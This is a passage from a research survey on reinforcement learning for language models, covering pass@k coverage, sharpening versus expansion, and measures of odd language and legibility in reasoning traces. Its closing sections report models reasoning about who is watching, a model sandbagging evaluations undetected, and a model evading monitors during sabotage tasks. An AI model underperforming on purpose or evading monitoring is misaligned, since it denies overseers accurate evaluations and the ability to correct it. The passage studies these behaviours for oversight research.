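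Controlled runs with a known recipe give clearer evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning. Oh and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. With PPO, its single-attempt success rate rose from 20.7 to 46.5 per cent, but its coverage at 128 attempts fell from 76.6 to 55.0 per cent. They then changed only the sampling during training, using a higher temperature for puzzles the model kept failing and a lower one for puzzles it had mastered. With this change, the success rate reached 61.1 per cent and coverage fell only to 69.7 per cent, which avoided about two thirds of the loss.

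Another way to limit the loss is to change the training objective. Ordinary RLVR gives the same credit for raising a success rate from 90 to 100 per cent as for raising one from 0 to 10. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with a KL penalty, training on pass@k instead is equivalent to multiplying the ordinary reward on each problem by k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹, where p is the success rate of the ideal trained model. For k = 8, the multiplier is 5.6 when p is 5 per cent and less than a millionth when p is 90 per cent. Training then focuses almost entirely on problems that are still hard for the model. Since such choices affect coverage so much, a pass@k comparison measures the effect of a particular training recipe, not a fixed limit of reinforcement learning.

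### Solved problems and human methods

Pass@k records whether an answer passed the check, but not how the model reached it. Suppose a base model solves a geometry problem with ordinary algebra in 2 per cent of its attempts. After training, the model solves it in 90 per cent of attempts with a trick that no person has used and that the base model would use once in a billion attempts. A coverage comparison counts this as a problem that both models solve. If the trained model also stopped solving ten other problems, its solved problems would be a strict subset of the base model's, even though it had moved away from imitation.

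The overlap between the problems the two models solve therefore can't support Yue's conclusion that the trained model's reasoning paths were already in the base model. As Matrenok and colleagues note, gains in pass@k don't prove that a model has found strategies outside the base model's distribution either. A newly solved problem may have a textbook solution that the model learned to carry out during training.

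Narrowing can even make a model less like people. If 60 per cent of people solve a problem with coordinates and 40 per cent with similar triangles, a model that always uses coordinates writes human-looking answers but has lost one of the methods people use. Forward KL would reflect this loss, but pass@k would not, because the model still solves the problem.

Besides checking answers, Wu's group measured how well ProRL and its starting model predicted reasoning traces written by DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. On the AIME 2024 questions that ProRL had lost, it predicted the Claude traces less well than the starting model did, with a perplexity of 2.12 compared with 1.70. On questions that neither model solved, the figures were 14.91 and 8.76. On the olympiad questions that ProRL had gained, its perplexity was lower than the starting model's, at 1.38 against 1.65. Because the traces came from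 other models, this doesn't measure distance from people, but the same test would work with recordings of people thinking aloud.

A researcher could also label the method used in each correct answer to the questions that both models solve. A method might be a departure from imitation if it accounts for most of the trained model's solutions but appears in none of several thousand correct answers from the base model and in none of the available human solutions. This would apply whether coverage had risen or fallen.

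## Cases where reinforcement learning reaches further than the base model

RLVR often narrows the range of problems a model can solve, but each of the six models in Wu and colleagues' recount also solved some problems that its starting model had failed at every attempt. Some of these gains may be luck, and some may be very rare successes that training made more common. Others may be genuine expansion, where training makes a kind of problem practically solvable for the first time. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 report expansion, but most allowed too few attempts, or gave the model too much outside help, to establish it. They better support the weaker claim that rewarding correct answers does more than make a model favour its most probable answers.

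### A test for expansion

The test needs a family of problems that one method solves, such as logic puzzles that a program can generate in unlimited numbers. It has four steps:

1. Sample the base model many times on each problem, using the best prompt available, and confirm that it never succeeds.
2. Train the model with reinforcement learning on some of the problems, without showing it any solutions.
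3. Sample the trained model on problems from the same family that it did not see in training, and check its reasoning as well as its answers.
4. Give the base model a fresh set of attempts at those held-out problems.

The first step is much more informative with a whole family of problems than with a single problem. If a base model fails all 8,192 attempts at each of 200 problems, its average success rate across them is below about 2 in a million, at 95 per cent confidence.

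Without the ban on solutions, a new ability might come from whoever wrote them rather than from reinforcement learning. Held-out problems rule out memorised answers. The fresh attempts in the last step show how many apparent gains are luck. A problem that the base model solves once in 8,192 attempts on average still has a 37 per cent chance of looking unsolvable in the first step.

### When every attempt fails

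Plain RLVR has trouble with the problems this test uses, because a group in which every answer fails contributes nothing to the update. Even a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would need about 1,250 groups of eight answers to the same question to get one that contains a success.

Sampling more answers per question makes a correct one more likely but takes more computation. Bansal and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model with either 5 or 64 answers per question. Even on questions the model rarely answered correctly, both settings reached similar accuracy, and the 5-answer setting needed less computation to do so.

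A curriculum avoids the problem by starting with questions that the model sometimes answers correctly. Suppose a hard question needs three steps, and the model gets each step right 10 per cent of the time, so it answers the question correctly once in a thousand attempts. Questions that need only one of the steps produce rewards a hundred times as often. If training on them raises the success rate on each step to 80 per cent, the success rate on the hard question rises to 51 per cent, although no answer to that question has yet earned a reward.

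Partial rewards give credit for progress towards a solution. In the chess experiments in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model earns a reward only if it finds every move in a puzzle's solution. If a puzzle needs four moves and the model finds each with a probability of 20 per cent, it earns a reward about once in 600 attempts. With a reward for each correct move, it would earn something in one attempt out of five.

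Partial credit can also reinforce the wrong behaviour. Bansal and colleagues gave a reward of 0.1 for using the right answer format. In an unlucky run from an early checkpoint, the reward on validation questions rose only to about 0.1, all of it from the format.

Longer training doesn't necessarily widen coverage, even though it gives rare successes more chances to occur and gains on easier questions more time to carry over to harder ones. Over the range that Shen and colleagues studied, each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute added a roughly constant amount to their chess models' single-attempt success rate. Pass@16 improved in the smallest model, which had 20 million parameters, but stayed nearly flat or fell slightly in the larger ones.

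### Problems solved only after training

ProRL, by Liu and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to extend the range of problems a model can solve through longer training alone. In Wu's recount, the trained model solved 48 problems that the starting model had failed at least 1,024 times each. This suggests some success, since the training relied on the model's own answers rather than on worked solutions. Running the starting model again on the 48 problems would show how many it had failed by chance.

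Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report much larger gains, but they gave their models outside help. They sampled 256 answers to each training problem in each of three runs, then sorted the problems by how many attempts the model needed before its first success. A teacher model wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 problems that the model had solved only after many attempts or not at all. The model learned to imitate these solutions, then trained with GRPO on problems that its earlier results suggested would be hard but solvable. The researchers repeated this cycle three times with each of five starting models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

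On AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, the curriculum models' average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than the starting models', while plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each problem once per model, the starting models left 538 problems unsolved, and the curriculum models solved 226 of them. The totals imply that the curriculum models also failed 38 problems that the starting models had solved. Chance alone would not produce such an uneven split. One model's counts look unreliable, because its pass@256 scores imply 53 unsolved problems where the paper counts 86. Without that model, the curriculum models still gained 173 problems and lost 33.

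This isn't a test of reinforcement learning alone, because the models also learned from the teacher's solutions. Each model had only about 60 to 100 of them, but Yue's group had already found that imitating a stronger model can widen coverage. Cai and colleagues compare their method with the starting models and with plain RLVR, but not with a model that only imitated the teacher's solutions, so readers can't tell how much the later reinforcement learning added.

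Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model distilled to reason at length, solved only 15.2 per cent of MATH-500 on the first attempt, compared with 49.8 per cent for the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A limit on answer length could explain this by cutting off long reasoning before the final answer, but the paper does not state one. If there was one, the model may have solved some of the "new" problems because it learned to finish within the limit.

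A control run in the same study comes closer to meeting the strict test. Plain RLVR, with no teacher, raised the pass@256 of Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025 from 12.2 to 36.7 per cent, a gain of about seven problems out of 30. The curriculum model reached 33.3 per cent. However, the starting model scored just 20.3 per cent on MATH-500 with one attempt per problem, so formatting or unfinished answers could account for part of this gain too. The number of attempts is also fairly small, since a model could fail a problem 256 times and still have a success rate of up to 1.2 per cent on it.

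### Why a rise at 16 or 32 attempts is not enough

Bansal and colleagues argue that the usual order of training explains why so many studies find sharpening. They applied different kinds of training to checkpoints saved during pretraining. In one pipeline, the model imitated one worked solution to each of a large set of school mathematics questions, then trained on the same questions with GRPO. In another, it skipped the worked solutions and went straight from pretraining to GRPO.

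Reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when it started directly from the pretrained checkpoint. When it followed supervised fine-tuning (SFT), pass@1 still rose but pass@32 fell slightly. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, direct reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2 to about 18 per cent. Bansal's group suggests that during reinforcement learning a model only refines the solutions it has already seen, but must find its own if it has seen none.

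The contrast depends partly on the choice of baseline. Direct reinforcement learning and the usual pipeline both raised pass@32 above the pretrained checkpoint's score, but in the usual pipeline the gain came from SFT, which raised the score substantially before reinforcement learning lowered it a little. From 10 billion tokens of pretraining onwards, the two pipelines ended with similar pass@32 scores. The experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a gain similar to that from SFT without solutions to copy. On the harder MATH questions, however, direct reinforcement learning did less well than the usual pipeline.

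However, sharpening alone can also raise pass@32. Suppose a model solves every problem 2 per cent of the time, and training raises this to 18 per cent. Pass@32 rises from 48 to nearly 100 per cent, although the model could already solve every problem in a practical number of attempts before training. Thirty-two failures in a row only show that the success rate is probably below 9 per cent. The prompts also differed. The pretrained checkpoints received eight worked examples, which they needed to answer reliably, while the trained models received none.

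The same difficulty applies to search agents. In *KARL* (2026), researchers at Databricks trained GLM 4.5 Air to answer questions by searching collections of documents. The training tasks were identifying something from a list of clues and writing reports from biomedical papers. An agent explored the documents and wrote the training questions, and improved versions of the agent then wrote more. To check whether search skills carry over, the paper also reports results on four kinds of search task that were absent from training, including questions about financial reports and software documentation. The model improved on these too, and the paper argues that the gains go beyond sharpening.

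Pass@16 would be weak evidence for that argument. The starting model could fail a question in all 16 attempts and still have a success rate of up to 17 per cent on it. Also, on four of the six tasks in the benchmark, the reference answer to a typical question contains several facts, and an agent can get partial credit for finding only some of them. The best score in 16 attempts could therefore improve even if no question went from impossible to possible. A stronger test would select questions on which the starting model found none of the required facts in thousands of searches.

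Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) show in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* that this concern arises in practice. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with a reward that increased with the probability the original model gave to an answer, regardless of whether the answer was correct. At the best checkpoint, pass@16 had risen from 45.6 to 60.0 per cent on AIME 2024 and from 40.0 to 53.3 per cent on AIME 2025. A model trained to give correct answers reached 64.4 and 48.9 per cent at its own best checkpoint. Favouring the original model's most probable answers therefore produced most of the gain from correctness training on AIME 2024 and a larger gain on AIME 2025.

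### Getting the gains by sampling alone

If reinforcement learning only made probable answers more probable, a better way of sampling from the base model might do the same without any training. Karan and Du proposed one such method, power sampling, in 2025. It draws whole answers in proportion to their base-model probability raised to a power, α. When α is greater than 1, it favours likely answers more strongly than ordinary sampling does.

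Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token choice separately. Suppose an answer can start in two ways. The first has probability 0.6 and leads to ten equally likely answers, each with probability 0.06 overall. The second has probability 0.4 and always leads to the same answer. With α set to 2, sharpening only the choice of opening selects the second opening 31 per cent of the time. Power sampling selects it 82 per cent of the time, because 0.4² is much larger than ten times 0.06². Power sampling can therefore avoid a likely opening that leaves the model unsure how to continue.

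Computing these probabilities exactly would require listing every possible answer. Power sampling instead generates an answer in blocks, repeatedly proposes rewrites of parts of it, and accepts or rejects each rewrite using a rule that favours more probable text. This takes much more computation per answer than ordinary sampling.

Mittal and colleagues reran the method on three models and compared it with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The table gives single-attempt accuracy in per cent, using the final checkpoints for reinforcement learning. HMMT is the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament.

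| Test and model | Original model | Power sampling, α = 1 | Power sampling, α = 4 | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-3B | 58.3 | 47.7 | 65.8 | 66.9 |
| Minerva, Qwen2.5-3B | 23.0 | 20.6 | 30.7 | 27.2 |
| MATH-500, Llama 3.2 3B | 38.2 | 30.5 | 46.3 | 51.5 |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B | 29.5 | 22.4 | 27.6 | 40.9 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B | 27.6 | 16.0 | 24.4 | 32.2 |
| HMMT 2025, Qwen3-4B | 9.4 | 5.5 | 6.9 | 16.6 |

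Power sampling recovered much of the gain from reinforcement learning on the easier tests and outperformed it on Minerva. It did worse than ordinary sampling on the three competitions, where reinforcement learning improved accuracy substantially. Mittal and colleagues conclude that sharpening can't account for all the benefits of reinforcement learning, particularly on hard problems.

The comparison probably understates what power sampling can do. With α set to 1, the method should reproduce the original model, since raising a probability to the power of 1 leaves it unchanged. Yet accuracy fell in all six rows, by as much as 11.6 points. The sampling program or its settings must therefore have reduced accuracy, and may have done so at α = 4 too.

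Training a model to favour its most probable answers also pushes it towards very short ones, because each extra token can only lower the probability of the whole answer. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 58.3 to 63.5 per cent at the best checkpoint, then fell to 19.6 per cent by the end of training. When the researchers calculated the reward over answers of a fixed length, final accuracy was 60.0 per cent. Rewarding correctness produced stable gains with or without the fixed length.

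These results show that checking answers adds information that the base model's probabilities lack, which counts against the claim that sampling can replace the reward. They don't show that the rewarded answers were new to the model. Power sampling may favour a wrong answer with a probability of 30 per cent over a correct one with 2 per cent, yet reinforcement learning can easily find the correct answer and make it more likely. This would still be sharpening in the broader sense, because the base model already produced the correct answer often enough to find in practice.

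### Rare moves in chess

Chess lets researchers study these changes one decision at a time. Shen and colleagues pretrained small language models on up to 52 billion tokens of human games from the website Lichess. They then used supervised fine-tuning to teach the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they trained the models with reinforcement learning on puzzles in which each position has a single best move.

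To see what training had changed, they sampled 128 reasoning traces per puzzle from a 50-million-parameter model and averaged the probabilities it gave each legal move after reasoning. They counted a "tail discovery" when the correct move started outside the model's three most probable moves, with a probability below 5 per cent, and training moved it into the top three. The comparison started from the SFT model, not the pretrained one.

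On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the SFT model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often strengthened correct moves from the tail of the SFT model's distribution, but it also more often strengthened wrong moves that the SFT model already preferred. This mixture helps explain why single-attempt success can improve while coverage barely changes.

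On one hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave about 95 per cent of the probability to a wrong move and almost none to the correct one. SFT spread the probability across many moves, although the correct move remained unlikely. Over 750 steps of reinforcement learning, the correct move became the most probable, while a different wrong move also kept a large share. The choice of starting point matters here because SFT had already weakened the pretrained model's strong preference for a wrong move before reinforcement learning began.

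The 5 per cent threshold is high for calling a move new, because a move with a probability of 4 per cent would almost certainly appear at least once in 128 attempts. A complete puzzle can still be much harder to solve, since the model must find every move. If a puzzle needs three moves and the model gives each a probability of 4 per cent, it succeeds about once in 16,000 attempts. Raising each probability to 60 per cent would increase the success rate to more than one attempt in five.

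Shen and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning works like power sampling. They raised the SFT model's move probabilities to a common power and looked for the value that best matched the trained model. After 750 steps, the best value was 1.35, so training had sharpened the distribution on average. But this reduced the difference between the two models by only 17 per cent. When they fitted a separate power to each position, the median reduction was 49 per cent, and the middle half of positions ranged from 8 to 93 per cent. A single power therefore explains little of what training did, although sharpening describes the change well in some positions.

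### New combinations of known skills

Reinforcement learning could also extend a model's reach by combining skills it already has. Shen and colleagues cite Yuan and others, who argued for this view in 2025, and Sun and others, who found sudden improvement on some problems and complete failure on others.

Better reliability on each step can make long procedures possible. Raising it from 70 to 97 per cent, for example, raises the chance of completing a 30-step procedure from about 2 in 100,000 to 40 per cent. In other cases, a model has two skills but hardly ever combines them. If it performs each correctly 90 per cent of the time but tries the combination only once in 10,000 attempts, training mainly has to make it try the combination more often.

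Researchers could distinguish these cases by measuring each skill separately and then prompting the base model to combine them. If the base model often succeeds after a short hint, it could already combine the skills but didn't do so unprompted. Researchers could also train a model on combinations of two skills and test it on combinations of five. Success on the five-skill combinations would be better evidence that the model had learned to combine skills in general rather than memorised particular pairs.

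The chess results suggest that this kind of generalisation has limits, at least in small models. After reinforcement learning, the models' reasoning included the correct sequence of moves more often, but the gains were much smaller for longer sequences. The reasoning covered more alternatives but did not extend much further ahead. What a model learned in pretraining also seems to matter. Bansal and colleagues found that adding 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning to pretraining made reinforcement learning much more effective on MATH, whereas making the model four times as large did not noticeably increase the gain.

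A new combination of human skills can count as a departure from imitation, but most should not. Almost any long answer puts familiar steps in an order nobody has written before, so if every new order counted, almost every long answer would be a departure. Excluding all combinations of familiar steps would be just as unhelpful, because even a very strange chess plan consists of legal moves that people know.

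A successful combination of skills that the base model almost never produced counts as a move away from human-like behaviour only if skilled people who know all the parts still don't use them together for that purpose. A model that learns to convert units, solve an equation and then check the result may be doing something its base model almost never managed, but the method is an ordinary human one. Similarly, a chess model that learns to solve puzzles that people solve on Lichess has not moved away from human play.

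## Measuring odd language in reasoning traces

Researchers have four main ways to measure language drift in reasoning traces. In rough order of effort, they can calculate how much of a trace is in a language other than the prompt's, look for words that are far more frequent than in human writing, have a grader score how legible the trace is, or test whether accuracy falls when they remove or paraphrase the odd passages. Only the last method can show whether the odd language helps the model answer correctly. All four require raw traces, ideally from the model both before and after reinforcement learning.

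### Text in another language

The share of text in another language is the easiest measure to compute, because it takes only the traces and a program that recognises languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) drew attention to language mixing. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a base model with reinforcement learning alone, and the model sometimes combined English and Chinese in a single trace. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. If 900 of a trace's 1,000 words are in that language, the reward is 0.9. Removing the other 100 words would add 0.1, a tenth of the reward for a correct answer if that reward is 1.

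When DeepSeek tested this reward on a 7-billion-parameter distilled model, mathematics scores stayed about the same and coding scores fell slightly. This is a small effect in one small model, but later papers often cite it as evidence that mixing languages helps models reason.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, used a fuller procedure. They removed mathematical notation, which is the same in English and Chinese, and sorted the remaining tokens by language according to their characters. They then counted the switches between languages and measured the share of tokens not in the prompt's language. The table shows results for MATH-500 problems translated into Chinese. QwQ is a family of reasoning models from Alibaba.

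| Model | Latest type of training | Problems with a switch | Switches per problem | Tokens not in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT and RLHF | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | RLVR | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | RLVR | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | RLVR | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |

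The measured increase in language switching again depends heavily on the baseline. QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages 20 times as often as the instruction-tuned Qwen model, but less than four times as often as the base model. The ratios differ because SFT and RLHF had suppressed switching that was already present in the base model. The prompt's language affects the result even more. With English prompts, QwQ-32B-Preview switched on only 0.6 per cent of problems, so a researcher who tested only in English would have found almost no switching.

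The ranking of models can also depend on the column. R1-Zero switched much less often than R1, yet more of its text was in the wrong language, apparently because its switches were longer. The low number of switches conflicts with DeepSeek's own account of R1-Zero. Li and colleagues suggest that their use of greedy decoding may explain the discrepancy.

Li and colleagues also examined successive checkpoints of a smaller model during reinforcement learning to find out which stage of training caused the mixing. Mixing increased as training went on, which is better evidence that reinforcement learning caused it than a comparison of finished models would be.

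Bilingual people also mix languages, so mixing alone doesn't show that a model has departed from human behaviour. For this reason, Sullivan and Koller doubt that it counts as language drift. Many of the switches in QwQ's traces look familiar, such as an English technical term in a Chinese sentence. People switch more in speech than in writing, so a comparison with written text will exaggerate how odd a model's mixing is. Recordings of bilingual people solving problems aloud would be a fairer baseline. However, *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) found that the languages models choose to mix often differ from what research on human speakers would suggest.

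A model can also abandon the prompt's language altogether, which leaves no mixing in the trace. In *Think Natively* (2025), leaving out the reward for language consistency improved a multilingual model's accuracy, but the model then answered every question in English. A count of language switches would be zero, even though all the text answering non-English prompts was in the wrong language. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) reports that traces similarly reverted during GRPO training to the language that dominated pretraining. This looks more like sharpening than a departure from imitation, because the model moves towards the language in which it has read the most human text.

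### Whether mixing languages helps

If mixing languages made models better at reasoning, training that rewards only final answers would tend to encourage it. Li and colleagues tested whether mixing helps by blocking English tokens while QwQ-32B-Preview worked on the Chinese version of MATH-500. Accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, though blocking tokens could reduce accuracy by itself because it forces a model to write text it would not normally write. The same restriction raised accuracy on fill-in problems from China's college entrance examination. The researchers suggest that the model was better at these problems in Chinese and switched to English out of habit.

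They then trained a small classifier to predict whether a particular switch would help. Using it to guide the model's choices improved accuracy by up to 2.92 points, so although some switching was useful, the model did not switch optimally on its own.

Other studies suggest that the choice of language matters more than mixing itself. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that restricting reasoning to Latin or Chinese characters substantially improved answers to questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* found that denser language switching had no significant effect on accuracy. A model that reasons better in English than in Hindi will gain from switching to English, as a bilingual student might. Models could produce all of these results without having found a way of reasoning that people lack.

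### Words that are unusually frequent

A word-frequency test can find odd word use in traces written in a single language. The researcher counts how often each word appears per million words in a large sample of traces and in a reference corpus of human writing, then divides the trace rate by the human rate. Words with the highest ratios are candidates for a closer look.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a model writes 2 million words of reasoning about chemistry and uses "lantern" 600 times, or 300 times per million words. The table compares how often four words appear in the model's reasoning, in general web text, and in chemistry solutions written by people.

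| Word | Traces, per million | Web text, per million | Ratio | Human solutions, per million | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| isotope | 200 | 1 | 200 | 160 | 1.25 |
| lantern | 300 | 3 | 100 | 1 | 300 |
| therefore | 1,500 | 100 | 15 | 1,200 | 1.25 |
| judge | 60 | 50 | 1.2 | 40 | 1.5 |

The reference corpus should match the subject of the reasoning traces. When the questions are about chemistry, "isotope" looks stranger than "lantern" compared with web text, but only "lantern" stands out compared with human solutions. The corpus should also match the kind of writing if possible, because polished solutions contain few words such as "wait" or "hmm".

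Most of the total can also come from very few traces. If 580 of the 600 uses of "lantern" came from one trace in which the model got stuck in a loop, the other 20 would amount to only 10 per million words. Researchers should report how many traces contain a word as well as how often it appears. They also need a rule for words that never occur in the reference corpus, because the ratio for those words would otherwise be infinite. A common one is to add a small number to every count.

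OpenAI's o3 is the best-known case of odd vocabulary. In 2025, Schoen and colleagues published an o3 trace that included "Now lighten disclaim overshadow overshadow intangible" and the word "vantage". Their study was joint work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. They found such words by comparing word frequencies in o3's reasoning with those in general web text and picking out the extreme outliers.

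*Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, March 2026) reports further examples from a stage of o3's reinforcement learning that came before any safety training. In one excerpt, the model considers who might be watching and writes "They can inspect vantage of conversation". The words "illusions" and "disclaim" appear in partly incoherent passages.

Frequency tests are much worse at finding ordinary words with new meanings. In the invented example, "judge" has an unremarkable frequency, but the model might have started using it for the program that scores its answers. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that, as training went on, o3 used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often, and increasingly used them to mean whatever was monitoring or grading it. Finding these words took extensive manual reading. Comparing each checkpoint with an earlier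 one would have shown that the words were becoming more common, but someone would still have had to read each use to find out what it meant.

METR noticed something similar in GPT-5, which seemed to use "Redwood" for almost anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that in five of their tests o3 used "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". This use of the word is odd, but people also turn company names into general terms.

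Counting single words also misses odd combinations of words. The GPT-5 passage that METR published, and that Sullivan and Koller reproduce, includes the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions", followed by the normal "Now final code steps". Each word in the first two lines is in any dictionary, but the combinations make no sense. Counting pairs or longer runs of words would help, but it needs far more text.

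### Grading legibility

A grader, either a person or a capable model, can take whole sentences into account. Grading requires written scoring instructions and some evidence that the scores match human readers' judgments.

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) compared 14 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Ten were reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero, QwQ, Qwen3 235B and six versions of Claude). The other four were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models distilled from R1. Jose divided the traces into chunks of about 5,000 characters and scored each chunk separately, with higher scores for less legible text.

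A chunk of an R1 trace that scored 1 was ordinary prose about a chemical reaction. A chunk that scored 5 included the words "the benz Sibelius would have lost the D", where "benz Sibelius" apparently replaced the chemical name "benzyne". A chunk that scored 8 contained the correct answer among unrelated words in several languages.

R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often produced illegible passages, and Qwen3 sometimes did. The Claude models' traces were much more legible. Qwen3 is hard to compare with the others because its training included SFT on clean traces after a stage of reinforcement learning. Even the models with illegible traces wrote their final answers in clear language. Illegible text was more common later in a trace. It was also more common on harder questions, even after adjusting for length.

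Jose also reports that larger models tended to be less legible than smaller ones with the same type of training, but size had little relation to legibility across all the models. There were few models of each type, so neither pattern is very certain.

DeepSeek-V3 almost never wrote illegible text, which supports the view that reinforcement learning caused the illegibility. But V3 is not the base model of R1-Zero. Both came from DeepSeek-V3-Base, and V3 went through SFT and RLHF, which encourage tidy writing. Grading V3-Base's traces would be a fairer but harder test, because Li and colleagues found that it often rambled about irrelevant matters. Researchers should also compare passages at similar positions in traces of similar length, because Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* that R1 sometimes wrote incoherent text when its input or its own reasoning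 became very long.

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind reached a very different result for R1 in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade traces from 0 (complete gibberish) to 4 (easy to follow throughout). R1 scored 99.2 per cent of the maximum and Qwen3 235B scored 97.3 per cent. No trace from any of the five models scored below 2.

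Differences in method could explain much of the disagreement:

- Emmons and colleagues graded only traces that led to correct answers, to avoid confusing poor legibility with poor ability. This leaves out many traces from the hardest questions, where Jose found the most illegible text.
- They gave each trace one grade. Occasional unintelligible phrases cost only one point, so a long trace with a single garbled passage could still score 3.
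- They report an average. R1's score is 0.032 points below the maximum of 4. If every imperfect trace scored 3, about one trace in 31 would contain some illegible text.

These differences don't prove that the two sets of results agree. Applying both scoring methods to the same traces would show whether they do, and would take fairly little work.

Emmons and colleagues checked their grader by damaging clear traces, for example by encoding them, replacing words with nonsense or imitating o3's odd style. Scores fell from near 100 per cent to between 0 and 50 per cent, so the grader can detect severe damage. They also compared its scores with those they expected for a series of hand-made traces, but these all concerned one chemistry problem and had already been used to improve the grader's instructions. A larger set of traces scored by independent human readers would be a better check, because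 a language model might give a high score to a passage that most people could not follow, or a low score to compressed notes that a specialist would understand.

Their scale also combines legibility with choice of language. A fluent Chinese trace in reply to an English question scores 0, the same as random characters. This makes sense if the intended reader is the person who asked the question, but it would misrepresent how far a model's language has moved from human usage. Researchers measuring drift should score legibility in the trace's own language and report the language separately.

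A score that combines legibility with completeness can hide even more, because it doesn't show which of the two is low. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (October 2026) uses the same scales with GPT-5.6-Luna as the grader. It multiplies the legibility score by a score for how completely the trace covers the necessary reasoning, then takes the square root. A trace that scores 4 for legibility and 1 for completeness gets 2 overall, as does an almost unreadable trace with every step present. The paper also reports worst-case scores, which are useful because a high average can hide a few very bad traces.

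All these grades lack a human baseline. People's rough notes are full of abbreviations and half-finished thoughts, and a strict grader might well score them below a typical Claude trace. A practical test could replace the grader's opinion. For example, *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) tests whether a trace helps weaker models solve the problem.

### Removing or paraphrasing the odd passages

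Removing odd passages from a trace can help show whether the model uses them. This requires inserting the edited trace into the model's context and having the model answer from there, which many commercial services don't allow.

Jose cut off QwQ's traces at the first chunk with a score of 6 or more. Another copy of the model then received the legible beginning and had to answer without further reasoning. Accuracy fell by 53 per cent. Jose also reports a 36 per cent increase in wrong answers. The two figures agree if the second means 36 percentage points, in which case accuracy fell from about 68 to 32 per cent.

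Such a large drop shows that something after the cut mattered, but it may not have been the illegible words. Cutting a trace short also removes any legible reasoning that follows, and the model may not have reached an answer yet. If QwQ's accuracy fell just as much when researchers cut fully legible traces at the same point on equally hard questions, the loss would come from stopping early, not from removing the odd language. Without this control, the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

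Jose also tested whether illegible traces were more likely to lead to correct answers. For each question, Jose sampled 100 answers from QwQ and calculated the correlation between legibility and correctness. The correlations were positive for some questions and negative for others, and their average was close to zero (0.061). Jose concludes that illegible text plays some part in the model's reasoning but is generally no more effective than ordinary language.

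That conclusion fits the data, but a correlation near zero could also result from two opposite effects that roughly cancel out. A model might write strange text mainly when it is stuck, which would make illegible traces less successful, while the text itself helps a little. Only an experiment that changes the text can distinguish these possibilities.

A better experiment would leave the rest of the trace in place and compare several edits:

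1. Delete only the odd passages.
2. Delete ordinary passages of the same length from similar positions.
3. Paraphrase the odd passages in plain language.
4. Paraphrase ordinary passages in the same way.

If deleting odd passages hurts the model's performance no more than deleting ordinary ones, the odd passages are not especially important. If deleting them hurts performance but paraphrasing them does not, their content matters and a reader can recover it. The most worrying result for oversight would be that paraphrasing odd passages hurts performance a lot while paraphrasing ordinary ones barely does, because the model would then depend on something the paraphrase left out.

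Even this design can give misleading results. The later part of a trace may repeat a result from the deleted passage, so the model can do without the passage. A capable paraphrasing model may correct a mistake or add a missing step, which would make the original wording look less useful than it was. It may also misinterpret a strange passage, and the bad paraphrase would then cause the loss of accuracy. Researchers could limit these problems by using several paraphrasing models and checking that their paraphrases agree.

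### Readable traces that reveal less

Developers now report how well their models' traces support monitoring, which is a broader question than odd wording. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) said the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the system card calls the decrease "substantial" and reports lower monitorability at most output lengths. Changes in output length therefore probably don't fully explain the decrease.

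OpenAI's reasons are that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what it wrote there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also found no evidence that Astra hid reasoning inside ordinary-looking text.

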